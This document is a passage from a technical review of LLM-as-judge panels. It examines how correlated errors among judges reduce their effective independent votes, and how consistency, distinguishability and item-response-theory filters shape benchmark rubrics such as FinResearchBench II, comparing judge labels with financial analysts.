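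More accurate judges make unanimity more trustworthy, even if their errors overlap more. In the same model, three judges that are each right 95% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.6, are wrong on 2.5% of unanimous items, compared with 5% of all items for a single judge. Unanimity also roughly halves the error rate for the judges that are right 80% of the time, from 20% to 9.4%. This is useful, but independent judges would have a far lower error rate on unanimous items.

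Repeated votes from a single model are especially redundant. On one dataset of paired answers, Yang, Hou and Yang found that the errors in such votes had correlations of 0.66 to 0.97. Their statistical model predicted the accuracy of these juries to within two percentage points, while predictions that assumed independent votes were typically off by eight or nine. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) sampled eight answers per question from a small model on a medical exam benchmark. All eight answers agreed at the first attempt on 746 questions and were wrong on 100 of them (13.4%). On a harder benchmark of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

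### Nine judges, about two votes

A panel of different models should do better than one model run repeatedly. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was natural language inference, not rubric grading. The judges read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli used 1,000 items from each of three inference datasets and counted a label as right if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators. On a fourth dataset, RewardBench, the judges chose the better of two chatbot answers.

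| Dataset | Effective votes | Accuracy of the nine-judge majority | Accuracy of the best single judge | Predicted majority accuracy with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The nine judges never provided more than two and a half effective independent votes. Their majority vote beat the best single judge only on MNLI, by a margin well within the noise.

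The judges were unanimous on 319 of the MNLI items and right on 290 of them, or 90.9%. Nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right on 99.99% of the items on which they were unanimous. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but the expected number under independence is less than one. They chose the same wrong label on 29 of the 51 and split between the two wrong labels on the other 22.

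Many of the 51 items counted as errors probably have more than one defensible label. Of these items, 36 came from the third of the dataset on which the annotators disagreed most, and on average 35% of annotators had chosen the panel's label, which Kohli counts as wrong. So the 9.1% error rate probably overstates how often the judges made a plain mistake. The rate still counts against premise 3, because the panel's label was not the annotators' most common one.

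Hard items explain part of the correlation, but how much is uncertain. Kohli simulated independent judges that were less accurate on items that divided the annotators, and concluded that difficulty explained only 7% of the gap between predicted and actual accuracy on MNLI. However, disagreement among people may be a poor guide to which items are hard for models. In a more informative simulation, Kohli drew ten human labels per item at random from the annotators' actual answers, so that any correlation between them could come only from the items. These ten simulated annotators had 5.8 effective votes, so item difficulty alone removed about four votes, while the nine models lost almost seven.

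None of the obvious changes to the panel helped much. Pairs of models from the same family had only slightly more correlated errors than other pairs, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between two models from different families, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93. When the judges reasoned step by step before answering, their errors became more alike. Established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and a panel of independent judges, apart from one unstable method that closed 21% on RewardBench but made the panel worse on AlphaNLI.

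A much larger panel had the same problem. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) ran 32 models on the same three inference datasets and found that they amounted to between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. A different panel of 32 amounted to 1.68 when labelling online comments as toxic or not. The count also depends on the panel's purpose, and for reproducing the full spread of human labels, the inference panels were equivalent to between 2.3 and 3.8 randomly chosen people.

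Li, Yu and Li also built panels of five and seven from the most accurate models, then replaced one or two members with weaker models whose errors overlapped less. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points in every case. They chose and scored the replacements on the same items, so the gain on new items would probably be smaller.

All of these tasks have short inputs and fixed answers. The effective number of votes could be higher or lower on rubric criteria, such as the financial ones that Luan and colleagues gave to three judges.

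### Why different models make the same mistakes

Models from competing companies learn from overlapping text and go through similar training, so their errors are probably related. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same errors on multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

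Models made more similar errors when they shared a developer or an underlying architecture. Two accurate models also tended to share more of their errors than two weak ones, even when they came from different companies. An evaluator who chooses the most accurate models for a panel may therefore get fewer mistakes, but disagreement among the judges may reveal a smaller share of them.

Kim and colleagues also found that when one of these models grades the others by comparing their answers with its own, it inflates the scores of models weaker than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it has made the same mistake. If every judge on a panel shared that mistake, the panel would approve the wrong answer unanimously.

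Models also tend to share errors in specialised fields. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a legal question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model gave the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but voting gave no way to identify which one.

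Near-universal agreement can also mean that the reference is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same supposedly wrong answer. In six of them, either the answer key was mistaken or more than one option was correct. This is a good reason to recheck an expert's label when every judge contradicts it, but the seven were extreme cases from about 12,000 questions. In most of the cases where all the models were marked wrong, the answer key was right.

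### Shared errors on rubric criteria

The most direct evidence on rubrics comes from *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026). They compared three LLM judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) with Jev, a classifier that assigns a probability to each permitted answer and writes no text. If its different design led to different mistakes, Jev would be a valuable extra member of a panel.

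Rao and Callison-Burch took the 12 errors that Jev had made with the most confidence on HealthBench's physician-labelled items, six of them false "met" labels and six false "not met" labels. Of the three LLM judges' 36 labels on these items, 32 repeated Jev's error. If the errors were independent, the expected number of repeats would be only 10, based on how often each judge made the same kind of error on other items with the same criterion and correct label.

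For 11 of the 12 items, the physicians had agreed with each other on one label, while several judges agreed on the other label, so premise 3 clearly fails for those 11.

Looking only at confident errors exaggerates the overlap. Across all 92 of Jev's errors on HealthBench, the LLM judges repeated 56%, compared with 28% expected by chance. They had less in common with a second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, repeating 16 of 36 labels on its most confident errors, compared with about nine expected. These figures don't give the share of unanimous labels that are wrong, because Rao and Callison-Burch started from known errors. They do show that rubric judges share many more errors than chance would produce, even on yes/no medical criteria.

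The majority label of the three LLM judges was right on 77.4% of the HealthBench items, slightly below Gemini alone at 79.6%. The panel did not beat the most accurate single judge on any of the study's nine datasets. That comparison favours the single judge, because Rao and Callison-Burch picked the best one after seeing the human labels.

Seven of the datasets mainly used graded scales, and on all seven the judges agreed more with each other than with the human labels. Accuracy was lowest on essays by English learners, where Jev and the three LLM judges all missed the human score on 64% of items, usually by scoring too low. Part of the reason may be that the judges on these datasets read rubrics written by Rao and Callison-Burch, while the human raters had followed each benchmark's own guidelines. If a guideline tells raters to overlook small slips, judges that never see it will all make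 the same error. Better instructions might fix this. Replacing the three LLM judges with more capable, more expensive models from the same companies only reduced how often they repeated Jev's confident errors on these datasets from 96% to 95%.

### When judges agree on something else

LLM judges can also make the same errors because they share an idea of quality that differs from people's. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, tested 42 LLM judges on two Indian-language benchmarks. Their clearest results come from five of the judges and 1,182 answers to everyday questions about health, finance and daily life, in eight languages. Three people rated each answer separately, so Mukherjee and colleagues could compare raters one to one instead of using an averaged human rating, which gives judges an advantage. The table gives the average correlation for each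 type of rater pair.

| Criterion | Two judges | Two humans | One judge and one human | Judge–human as a share of human–human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 66% |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 88% |

On the first two criteria, which Mukherjee and colleagues class as subjective, the judges were as consistent with each other as the humans were. The first two columns alone don't show that the judges could replace the humans. If both groups had responded to the same quality with the same amount of noise, a judge's scores would also have correlated with a human's at about 0.36. The much lower figures suggest that the judges partly agreed about something the humans didn't consider important, or missed something the humans did consider important.

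Judges came closer to humans on task quality, which asks whether an answer meets requirements that a rater can verify. This fits the pattern in research reports and essays, where judges did best on criteria that specify what to look for. But task quality is only one criterion, and the line between subjective and verifiable criteria is debatable, since a rater with good sources could check many hallucinations.

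Averaging more judges brought the scores closer to people's, but each added judge helped less than the last. Mukherjee and colleagues compared panels of different sizes with a single human, scoring both against the average of the other two raters. On task quality, two judges together were enough to beat the human. On linguistic acceptability, an unlimited number of similar judges would reach a correlation of about 0.40 if the trend continued, compared with 0.43 for the human. For hallucinations, the corresponding figures are 0.43 and 0.44, so a large panel could nearly match one person on that criterion, although a panel of people would still do better.

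Judges agreed with each other far more than with humans in Bengali, but hardly more in Telugu. On the other benchmark, which covers community health, judges choosing between two answers agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.445, but with people at only 0.128. That dataset merges its annotators' judgments into a single reference, so it doesn't show how well the annotators agreed with one another.

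### Rewriting criteria until the judges agree

If a panel splits because a criterion is unclear, rewriting the criterion should produce more unanimous labels. In an October 2026 experiment, *Agreement Without Alignment* tested whether those labels would also be better. The researchers fixed their hypotheses and statistical tests before the evaluation began, but recorded them in their own version-controlled files rather than in an external registry.

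They divided the rubrics for three benchmarks into 75 clauses and had five judges from three companies apply them to a development sample. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the 23 clauses that had caused the most disagreement within their rubrics. It saw the disputed items and the judges' reasons, but no human labels. As a control, it rewrote 23 clauses chosen at random from the rest in the same way.

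On SummEval, a benchmark of news summaries, rewriting the disputed clauses raised the judges' alpha from 0.577 to 0.646, an increase of 0.069 (95% interval 0.046 to 0.092). Rewriting the control clauses left alpha at 0.572, so the gain came from choosing the disputed ones. Agreement with the expert ratings, measured by Kendall's tau, went from 0.501 to 0.494. The interval for that change is −0.037 to 0.021, so the true change could be a small improvement or a slightly larger loss.

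On HealthBench and a set of chatbot dialogues, the rewriting did not significantly change either kind of agreement. HealthBench was a weak test because the rewritten criteria affected only 15% of its items. On all three benchmarks, agreement with humans was lower after rewriting the disputed clauses than after rewriting the control clauses. None of those differences was statistically significant, so they are at most a hint that the targeted rewriting did harm.

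A model given only the judges' disagreement cannot determine which reading of a criterion the experts intended. Rewording the criterion to accept a hint at a risk could make the Norvane judges unanimous just as easily as rewording it to require an explicit statement of the risk. The disagreement still helps find the criteria that need a person's attention.

### The case for panels

Panels still have advantages, and the most basic is that they cancel individual judges' quirks. If one judge is unusually strict about vague wording and the other two aren't, the majority label removes most of the effect. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that average bias in sentiment and toxicity ratings fell steadily as the panel grew from one judge to five, with the largest improvement coming from the second judge. The formula for effective votes predicts this pattern, since most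 of the independent information comes from the first few judges.

Comparing a panel with its best member is also a demanding test, because an evaluator can't identify the best judge without human labels. The average member of Kohli's panel was right on 67.5% of the MNLI items, and the majority vote was right on 72.0%. This 4.5-point gain is worthwhile for an evaluator who would otherwise pick a judge at random.

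Panels sometimes beat their best member too. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data for online shops, combined 21 configurations of LLM judges. Together they had only about 2.6 effective votes, but the panel outperformed every individual judge. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-judge panels was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge and cost three times as much.

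A split vote also signals that the majority is more likely to be wrong. Kohli's panel was right on 90.9% of the MNLI items when it was unanimous but on only 63.1% when it was split. Of the majority's 280 errors, 251 fell on split items, so an expert who corrected every split item would have removed 90% of the errors but would have had to label 681 of the 1,000 items. A three-judge panel splits less often, which leaves the expert fewer items to review but leaves more errors among the unanimous items. In the model with an error correlation of 0.39, the expert would review 29% of items and catch 62% of the majority's errors.

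A stricter unanimity rule leaves more cases undecided. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) used LLM judges to predict which version of a product would win an A/B test, which shows different versions to different users. Each judge cast 16 votes, equivalent to between 1.9 and 2.6 independent votes. Accepting a prediction only when two judges were each unanimous across their 16 votes raised kappa with the real outcomes to 0.39, but covered 21% of the tests.

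Challenging a unanimous answer can expose some errors that voting misses. Wang and colleagues had their model search for evidence against its own unanimous answers and then answer again. It abandoned 14% to 27% of the wrong answers and only 3% to 6% of the right ones. A changed answer is therefore a good reason to send an item to an expert, but the model kept most of its wrong answers.

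## How consistency and distinguishability filters select gold rubrics

Evaluators can also use agreement among LLM judges to choose a benchmark's criteria. If three judges always agree when they apply a criterion, an evaluator might keep it without asking an expert whether it is clear or useful. This depends on premise 4, that the surviving criteria are worth including and the judges' labels on them match experts' labels. Luan and colleagues built FinResearchBench II this way in July 2026, and some of the same researchers soon described a weakness in the method.

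### From users' questions to 14,450 criteria

Luan and colleagues began with questions that people typed into a working financial research service in February and March 2026. They removed personal information, sorted the questions into seven categories, such as stock comparisons and trading advice, and sampled 104 across the categories. The questions are vague, as real ones tend to be. For example, one user asked for an analysis of whether a company's stock would rise or fall the next day.

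Ten commercial research tools each wrote a report on every question, 1,040 reports in all. For each question, LLMs then used the ten reports to write yes/no criteria covering comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability. This produced 14,450 criteria, an average of 139 per question.

Three judges (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro) labelled every criterion on all ten reports about its question, which required 433,500 labels. To save money and time, the judges received a report's whole list of criteria in a single request, although the published prompt template has room for only one criterion.

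Such long lists might make the labels inconsistent, so Luan and colleagues ran the same prompts three times on a sample. The judge gave the same label in all three runs on 91.0% of 6,625 items. Instruction-following criteria were the most stable, at 93.2%, and insight criteria the least, at 90.0%.

Even a 9% flip rate matters, because each criterion is filtered on 30 labels (three judges on ten reports). If the flips were spread evenly, each label would have about a 3% chance of differing from the judge's usual answer, and about 61% of criteria would have at least one such label. Flips probably cluster on vague criteria, which would lower that figure. Even so, running the same panel again would probably select a somewhat different set of criteria.

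### The two filters on a small grid

The consistency filter keeps a criterion only if all three judges agree on every one of the ten reports. Their shared answer can be "yes" for one report and "no" for another.

The distinguishability filter then takes the majority label for each report and keeps a criterion only if at least one report is labeled "yes" and at least one "no". Luan and colleagues call the criteria that pass both filters "consensus-derived gold rubrics". They define "gold" as reproducible and informative, and say that passing the filters doesn't prove a criterion is correct.

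Suppose four tools write reports on the Norvane Pigments question, and three judges apply four criteria. Each cell below gives the labels of judges A, B and C, in that order, with Y for "yes" and N for "no".

| Criterion: the report... | Report 1 | Report 2 | Report 3 | Report 4 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gives the size of the fall in net profit | YYY | YYY | YYY | YYY | dropped: always met |
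| compares the margin with a competitor's | NNN | YYY | NNN | YYY | kept |
| identifies a risk that could delay the recovery | YNY | YYY | NNN | YYY | dropped: one split |
| estimates how much each cause contributed | NNN | NNN | NNN | NNN | dropped: never met |

Judge B's "no" on Report 1 is the only dissent among 48 labels, but it is enough for the consistency filter to remove the criterion about risk, the only one that separated Report 1 from Report 3. With majority labels on all four criteria, Reports 1 to 4 score 50%, 75%, 25% and 75%. On the three remaining criteria, they score 33%, 67%, 33% and 67%, so Reports 1 and 3 are tied.

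The distinguishability filter then removes the criterion that every report meets and the one that none meets. The scores become 0%, 100%, 0% and 100%. The order hasn't changed, but the gap between the best and worst reports has grown from 33 points to 100.

### What the filters kept

In FinResearchBench II, 3,687 of the 14,450 criteria (25.5%) passed the consistency filter, and 2,600 (18.0%) also passed the distinguishability filter. The second filter removed 1,087 criteria, 1,056 that every tool met and 31 that no tool met. This imbalance is to be expected, since a model that writes criteria from a set of reports will mostly describe what the reports already contain. Criteria that no tool meets are still useful for finding what all the tools lack.

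The table gives the share of criteria that each tool met. The "Internal System" is a tool that Luan and colleagues evaluated but did not name. Most of these researchers work at the companies StepFun and FinStep.

| Tool | 3,687 consistent criteria | 2,600 gold criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi | 69.95% | 58.58% |
| Doubao | 66.37% | 53.50% |
| Gemini | 66.23% | 53.31% |
| Internal System | 64.36% | 50.65% |
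| ChatGPT | 61.57% | 46.69% |
| Qwen | 61.54% | 46.65% |
| Metasota | 57.26% | 40.58% |
| AutoGLM | 52.48% | 33.81% |
| Minimax | 47.30% | 26.46% |
| Perplexity | 44.32% | 22.23% |

The second filter left the ranking unchanged and widened the gap between first and last from 25.6 to 36.4 percentage points. Both results follow from arithmetic, though Luan and colleagues take them as evidence that the gold criteria discriminate better. Kimi, in first place, met 1,523 of the 2,600 gold criteria, and Perplexity, in last, met 578. Adding back the 1,056 criteria that every tool met brings Kimi to 2,579, which is 69.95% of the 3,687 criteria before the filter, and Perplexity to 1,634. Kimi leads by 945 criteria either way. Dividing by 2,600 instead of 3,687 makes every gap between tools 42% wider, whatever the quality of the criteria.

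The filter saves money because each new tool needs 29% fewer labels, but the pass rate no longer gives the share of requirements a report meets. Kimi's pass rate is 58.58% with the filter and 69.95% without it, for the same reports. Educational testers distinguish norm-referenced tests, which rank people against each other, from criterion-referenced tests, which measure whether someone has mastered the material. Dropping questions that everyone answers correctly suits a norm-referenced test. In a criterion-referenced test, those questions may cover the most basic requirements, and a later tool that fails one should lose marks for it.

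The number of gold criteria also varies widely by question, from six to 47. A question with 47 criteria counts almost eight times as much toward the overall pass rate as one with six. Luan and colleagues therefore also averaged the pass rates by question, which ranked the models in the same order. They treat the ranking as a set of tiers, which is sensible because Doubao leads Gemini by only about five criteria and ChatGPT leads Qwen by about one.

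### Dropping a judge, holding out tools

In one of two robustness checks, Luan and colleagues removed each judge in turn, selected the criteria again using the other two, and compared the new ranking of the ten tools with the original. Spearman's correlation was 0.988 each time, because ChatGPT and Qwen, which were next to each other in the ranking, swapped places and nothing else changed.

This check also tests whether a judge favours its own company's tool. Gemini stayed third without the Gemini judge. ChatGPT fell one place without the GPT judge, but its lead over Qwen had been negligible. Rankings are a coarse test of favouritism, however, because Gemini could have lost more than two points without falling behind the Internal System. Under a unanimity rule, a lone favourable vote also splits the panel and removes the criterion for all the tools, rather than raising the favoured tool's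 score.

In the other check, Luan and colleagues selected criteria using only seven of the ten tools, then ranked all ten with them. They repeated this for all 120 ways of leaving out three tools. The correlation with the original ranking averaged 0.978 and never fell below 0.891. The three held-out tools kept their original order in 112 of the 120 cases. Exactly eight of the 120 trios contain both ChatGPT and Qwen, so the near-tie between them could account for every failure.

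The ranking therefore doesn't depend heavily on one judge or on the particular tools used for filtering. But the held-out tools' reports had helped generate the candidate criteria, so these tools were not entirely new to the benchmark. A tool that covers topics missing from all ten sets of reports would get no credit for them, and this check couldn't detect that.

Neither check can detect a mistake that the judges share. *Agreement Without Alignment* gives an example from its preliminary tests. One HealthBench criterion passes a response only if it does not ask the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna both marked it "met" for a response that consisted entirely of follow-up questions. Claude's explanation was correct that the response should fail, but its label contradicted the explanation. A consistency filter would count these labels as agreement, and removing either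 judge would leave the other's error in place.

Checking for shared mistakes requires evidence from people. *CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.88 between the tools' scores on the same benchmark and a human ranking of the tools. The scores came from a different selection of criteria, and the paper doesn't explain who produced the human ranking or how. The result is encouraging evidence for the broad order of the tools, but it doesn't establish that experts would endorse individual criteria.

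### Why more systems leave fewer criteria

*CalibratedRubric* also appeared in July 2026. Four of its eight authors had worked on FinResearchBench II, so it is a revision by some of the method's designers and not an independent test. Its main criticism is that the consistency filter becomes harder to pass each time the benchmark adds a system.

Suppose each judge independently gives a label that differs from the expert's with probability *e*. Three judges agree on one report if they are all right, with probability (1 − e)³, or all wrong, with probability e³. A criterion tested on *M* systems has to get through this *M* times:

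share of criteria kept = [(1 − e)³ + e³]^M

Chen and colleagues applied the formula to the 25.5% of criteria that survived with ten systems. That share implies 87.2% agreement on each report and an error rate of about 4.5%. The share surviving would fall to 6.5% with 20 systems and 0.4% with 40, even if the judges and criteria stayed the same.

The error rate in this calculation is not a good estimate of how often the judges are wrong, because errors the judges share barely reduce the number of survivors.

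Chen and colleagues checked the prediction on 843 of the benchmark's criteria that had complete labels from three judges on 11 to 13 systems. They calculated how often each criterion would survive if the benchmark had used a smaller random selection of those systems. If the judges split on only one of 12 systems, the criterion survives whenever the selection leaves that system out. That happens 67% of the time with four systems, 17% with ten and never with all 12.

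| Systems | Formula, with e = 4.2% | Pass consistency | Pass distinguishability | Pass both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.0% | 80.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 77.4% | 66.7% | 31.2% | 17.1% |
| 4 | 59.9% | 49.9% | 56.5% | 22.2% |
| 6 | 46.3% | 39.5% | 68.5% | 21.2% |
| 8 | 35.8% | 32.5% | 76.0% | 19.6% |
| 10 | 27.7% | 27.3% | 81.4% | 18.0% |
| 12 | 21.5% | 24.8% | 82.8% | 15.7% |

Adding systems makes a criterion less likely to pass the consistency filter, because the judges have more chances to disagree, but more likely to pass the distinguishability filter, which requires at least one system to meet the criterion and another to miss it. The share of criteria that pass both filters peaks at 22.2% with four systems and falls to 15.7% with 12.

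The consistency filter does remove many criteria that are harder to apply. The judges agreed on 80.1% of individual items, so if every criterion had been equally likely to split them, only about 11% would have survived the filter across ten systems. In fact 27.3% did, so splits must cluster on particular criteria. Chen and colleagues got a better fit when they let the rate of agreement vary between criteria, although the predicted share of surviving criteria still fell as systems were added.

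Criteria that are easy to apply consistently are less likely to separate the systems. With ten systems, 81.4% of all criteria separated at least two of them, but only about 66% of those that passed the consistency filter did. Requiring perfect agreement therefore leaves a larger share of criteria that every system meets or every system misses.

### A softer threshold

Chen and colleagues replace unanimity on every report with a score for each criterion:

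agreement score = (1 + reports on which all judges agree) ÷ (2 + all reports)

The added 1 and 2 pull the score towards one half when there are few reports, so a short run of agreement doesn't count as proof. The strictest threshold tested required a score of at least 0.80. The Norvane criterion about risk has unanimous labels on three of four reports, so it scores 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67, and fails. If the panel agreed on nine reports out of ten, the score would be 10 ÷ 12, or 0.83, and the criterion would pass. The rule allows two splits with 15 systems and seven with 40, so a larger benchmark doesn't automatically lose most of its criteria.

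Chen and colleagues tested the threshold against the attorneys' rubric labels from JudgmentBench. Kappa between the LLM panel's majority labels and the attorneys' labels rose from 0.604 with no filter to 0.743 with the threshold at 0.80.

The second kappa covers only the criteria that survived the filter. The filter removed criteria on which the judges and the attorneys tended to disagree, without making any judge's labels more accurate. Removing those criteria is useful, but how useful depends on how many the filter removed, which Chen and colleagues don't report for JudgmentBench. On two sets of finance tasks, the same threshold removed more than half the criteria.

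The agreement score was also a weak predictor of which individual criteria had reliable labels. Its correlation with human–LLM agreement on JudgmentBench was 0.127, which explains less than 2% of the variation. The correlations in finance were higher, at 0.589 and 0.558, but the reference labels there came from LLMs. The finance figures therefore mostly show that when LLMs agreed with each other on a criterion, they also tended to agree with an LLM reference.

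Better agreement with the attorneys' labels wouldn't necessarily make the rubrics a better measure of legal work, because Yang and colleagues found that the attorneys' own rubric scores barely followed the intended order of quality.

### Choosing criteria with item response theory

The distinguishability filter gives every criterion it keeps the same status, whether nine of ten systems meet it or five do. It also ignores which systems meet a criterion, so one that only the weakest system meets passes as easily as one that only the strongest meets.

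Chen and colleagues use item response theory to choose between the survivors. Test designers developed this theory in the 1950s and 1960s, and exams such as the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school, rely on it. It places each system's ability (θ) and each criterion's difficulty (*b*) on the same scale. The probability that a system meets the criterion is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−a × (θ − b)))

where *a* is the criterion's discrimination, meaning how sharply the probability rises with ability. A system whose ability equals the criterion's difficulty has a 50% chance of meeting it. The information that the criterion provides about a system is

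information = a² × P × (1 − P)

If *a* is 1, a criterion that a system has a 50% chance of meeting provides 0.25 units of information about the system. If the system is three points above the criterion's difficulty, it has a 95% chance of meeting the criterion, and the information falls to about 0.045. Criteria that are very easy or very hard for a system therefore provide little information about it. Doubling *a* quadruples the information from a criterion at the system's level. The standard error of a system's estimated ability is 1 divided by the square root of the total information, so quadrupling the total information halves the error.

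Chen and colleagues add one criterion at a time and discount information about ability levels that the chosen criteria already cover, because taking the most informative criteria could produce a rubric full of requirements of similar difficulty. Their procedure achieves at least 63% of the best possible value of their coverage measure, although they still assume that the criteria provide independent evidence.

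They tested it by splitting the criteria into random halves, picking criteria from one half, and comparing the resulting ranking of 15 systems with the ranking from the other half. On finance questions that call for a decision, such as whether to buy a stock, it took 49 chosen criteria or 131 random ones to reach a correlation of 0.95. On finance questions about evidence, it took 28 or 51.

The 49 criteria thus matched a larger random sample, not the complete set. Most of the gain probably came from choosing criteria of suitable difficulty. A simpler model that gives every criterion the same discrimination was better on five of the six datasets by both statistical tests. Compared with just taking the most informative criteria, discounting information already covered raised the average rank correlation by 0.008 on the decision questions and 0.006 on the evidence questions, with no significant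 gain elsewhere.

The same experiment also compared random criteria that had passed the original strict filters with random criteria from the whole pool. On the decision questions, their average correlations with the reference ranking were 0.847 and 0.828, respectively. The strict filters helped more on one set of evidence questions with six systems, where the correlations were 0.463 and 0.369. But they left only four criteria for creative tasks and none for one set of high-risk tasks. An evaluator who only wants a stable ranking may gain little from requiring unanimity.

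All these correlations use a reference ranking from the same judges, so a small rubric that reproduces the ranking will also reproduce any bias the judges share. The model also assumes that one underlying ability explains performance on every criterion. If weaker tools tend to do better on a criterion, its fitted discrimination is negative and the selection rule excludes it. Such a criterion may be faulty, but it could also measure something the leading tools do badly, such as admitting uncertainty. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) uses difficulty and discrimination to estimate how much each criterion would add before a judge labels it, but restricts the method to rubrics whose criteria all indicate one shared quality.

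### Prosa's five filters

Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Prosa*, filter criteria without requiring the judges to agree. Prosa contains 1,000 real conversations between Brazilian users and chatbots. GPT-5.2 wrote 12,920 yes/no criteria for them after seeing three strong models' responses to each conversation, and GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash and the Brazilian model Sabiá-4 graded 16 models. The five filters remove:

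- trivial criteria, which all 16 models meet according to the judges' majority labels
- impossible criteria, which all 16 models fail
- misaligned criteria, which the two highest-scoring models fail and the lowest-scoring model meets
- unstable criteria, on which GPT-4.1 changed its label when it graded one model's responses three times
- questions that have no criteria left.

Together the filters removed 4,512 criteria (34.9%) and 19 questions, far less than the 82% of criteria that FinResearchBench II discarded. They don't penalize a criterion when judges disagree on it. The judges were unanimous on 87.6% of items before filtering and 83.8% afterwards, so they had agreed on about 95% of the removed items. With 16 models, a strict consistency filter would have kept only about 12% of the original criteria if splits were spread evenly across them, or more if the splits were clustered.

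The gap between first and last place grew from 33.3 points to 48.9, and the average gap between neighbours in the ranking grew from 2.22 points to 3.26. As in FinResearchBench II, much of this increase follows arithmetically from removing criteria. If every model had received the same label on each removed criterion, removing 34.9% of the criteria would have widened the gap between first and last place to about 51 points.

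A more informative result is that all three judges ranked the 16 models in the same order after filtering. Before filtering, the two judges that differed most already agreed on 14 of the 16 positions, but they agreed on only seven when they gave each response a single score from 1 to 10. Switching to yes/no criteria therefore accounted for most of the improvement. Malaquias Junior and colleagues conclude that the cheapest judge can grade a new model for about $2.10.

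All three judges applied the same criteria, so their agreement on the ranking doesn't rule out a bias in those criteria. GPT-5.2 wrote them while it could see its own response, and it then ranked first. It may simply have been the best model, but changing the judge can't settle the question. The filter for misaligned criteria uses the benchmark's ranking to decide which criteria are faulty, so it tends to remove evidence against the top-ranked models. Malaquias Junior and colleagues list a comparison of the results with human judgments as future work.

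### When stable labels are worse labels

Filters for training can test stability and contrast together. *RAR^2* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses rubric scores as rewards to train language models. For each criterion, one judge labels 16 responses five times each. If the judge always answers "yes" for half the responses and "no" for the rest, the criterion reflects a stable difference between them. If it answers at random, the average labels still vary between responses, but only because of noise.

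A criterion passes if there is enough evidence for this condition:

variance between responses ≥ variance from judge noise ÷ labels per response

The variance between responses measures how much the judge's underlying probability of answering "yes" varies from one response to another, which Yin and colleagues estimate with a statistical model. During training on HealthBench, more than 40% of the criteria had unstable labels. A model trained with the filter scored 49.7% on HealthBench, compared with 46.2% when trained on all the criteria.

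The study also shows that choosing the more consistent setting for a judge can mean choosing the less accurate one. The judge became more consistent when the researchers used greedy decoding, in which a model always chooses the most probable next word. But its agreement with experts was more than 15% lower than it was with high reasoning effort. Some of that loss may come from less reasoning rather than from removing the randomness.

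Yin and colleagues limit the damage their filter can do in two ways that FinResearchBench II does not. They keep a criterion when there is too little evidence to drop it or when a policy for the field protects it, so a required safety warning can stay in the rubric even if every response includes one. They also use the filter only for training, and restore the full rubric when they evaluate the finished model.

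## The test of a three-judge panel against three financial analysts

FinResearchBench II discarded 82% of its candidate criteria using labels from three LLM judges alone. Luan and colleagues justify this with one comparison, for which three financial analysts labelled a sample of the same items. The comparison is good evidence for premise 1, that judges agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. It provides much less evidence for premises 3 and 4, which the filters also depend on.

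### The design and the authors' reading

Three financial analysts and the benchmark's three judges labelled 4,052 items "yes" or "no". The analysts had about ten years' experience. The sample is 2.8% of the 144,500 items that result from applying each of the 14,450 criteria to ten reports.

| | Analysts unanimous | Analysts split | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges unanimous | 2,867 (same label on 2,829) | 569 | 3,436 |
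| Judges split | 245 | 371 | 616 |
| Total | 3,112 | 940 | 4,052 |

Luan and colleagues emphasise the 2,867 items on which both panels were unanimous. The panels gave the same label on 2,829 of these (98.67%). Over all 4,052 items, the judges' majority label matched the analysts' on 90.42%. Luan and colleagues also report that judges agreed with analysts more than the analysts agreed with each other (0.848 against 0.811). On this basis they let the judges replace experts for screening, but they don't treat "gold" as proof that a criterion is correct.

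The judges tended to split on the same items as the analysts. The analysts split on 371 of the 616 items on which the judges split (60%), but on only 569 of the 3,436 items on which the judges were unanimous (17%). If the judges' and analysts' splits had been unrelated, both panels would have split on about 143 items instead of 371. Unanimity among these judges is therefore evidence that an item is clear.

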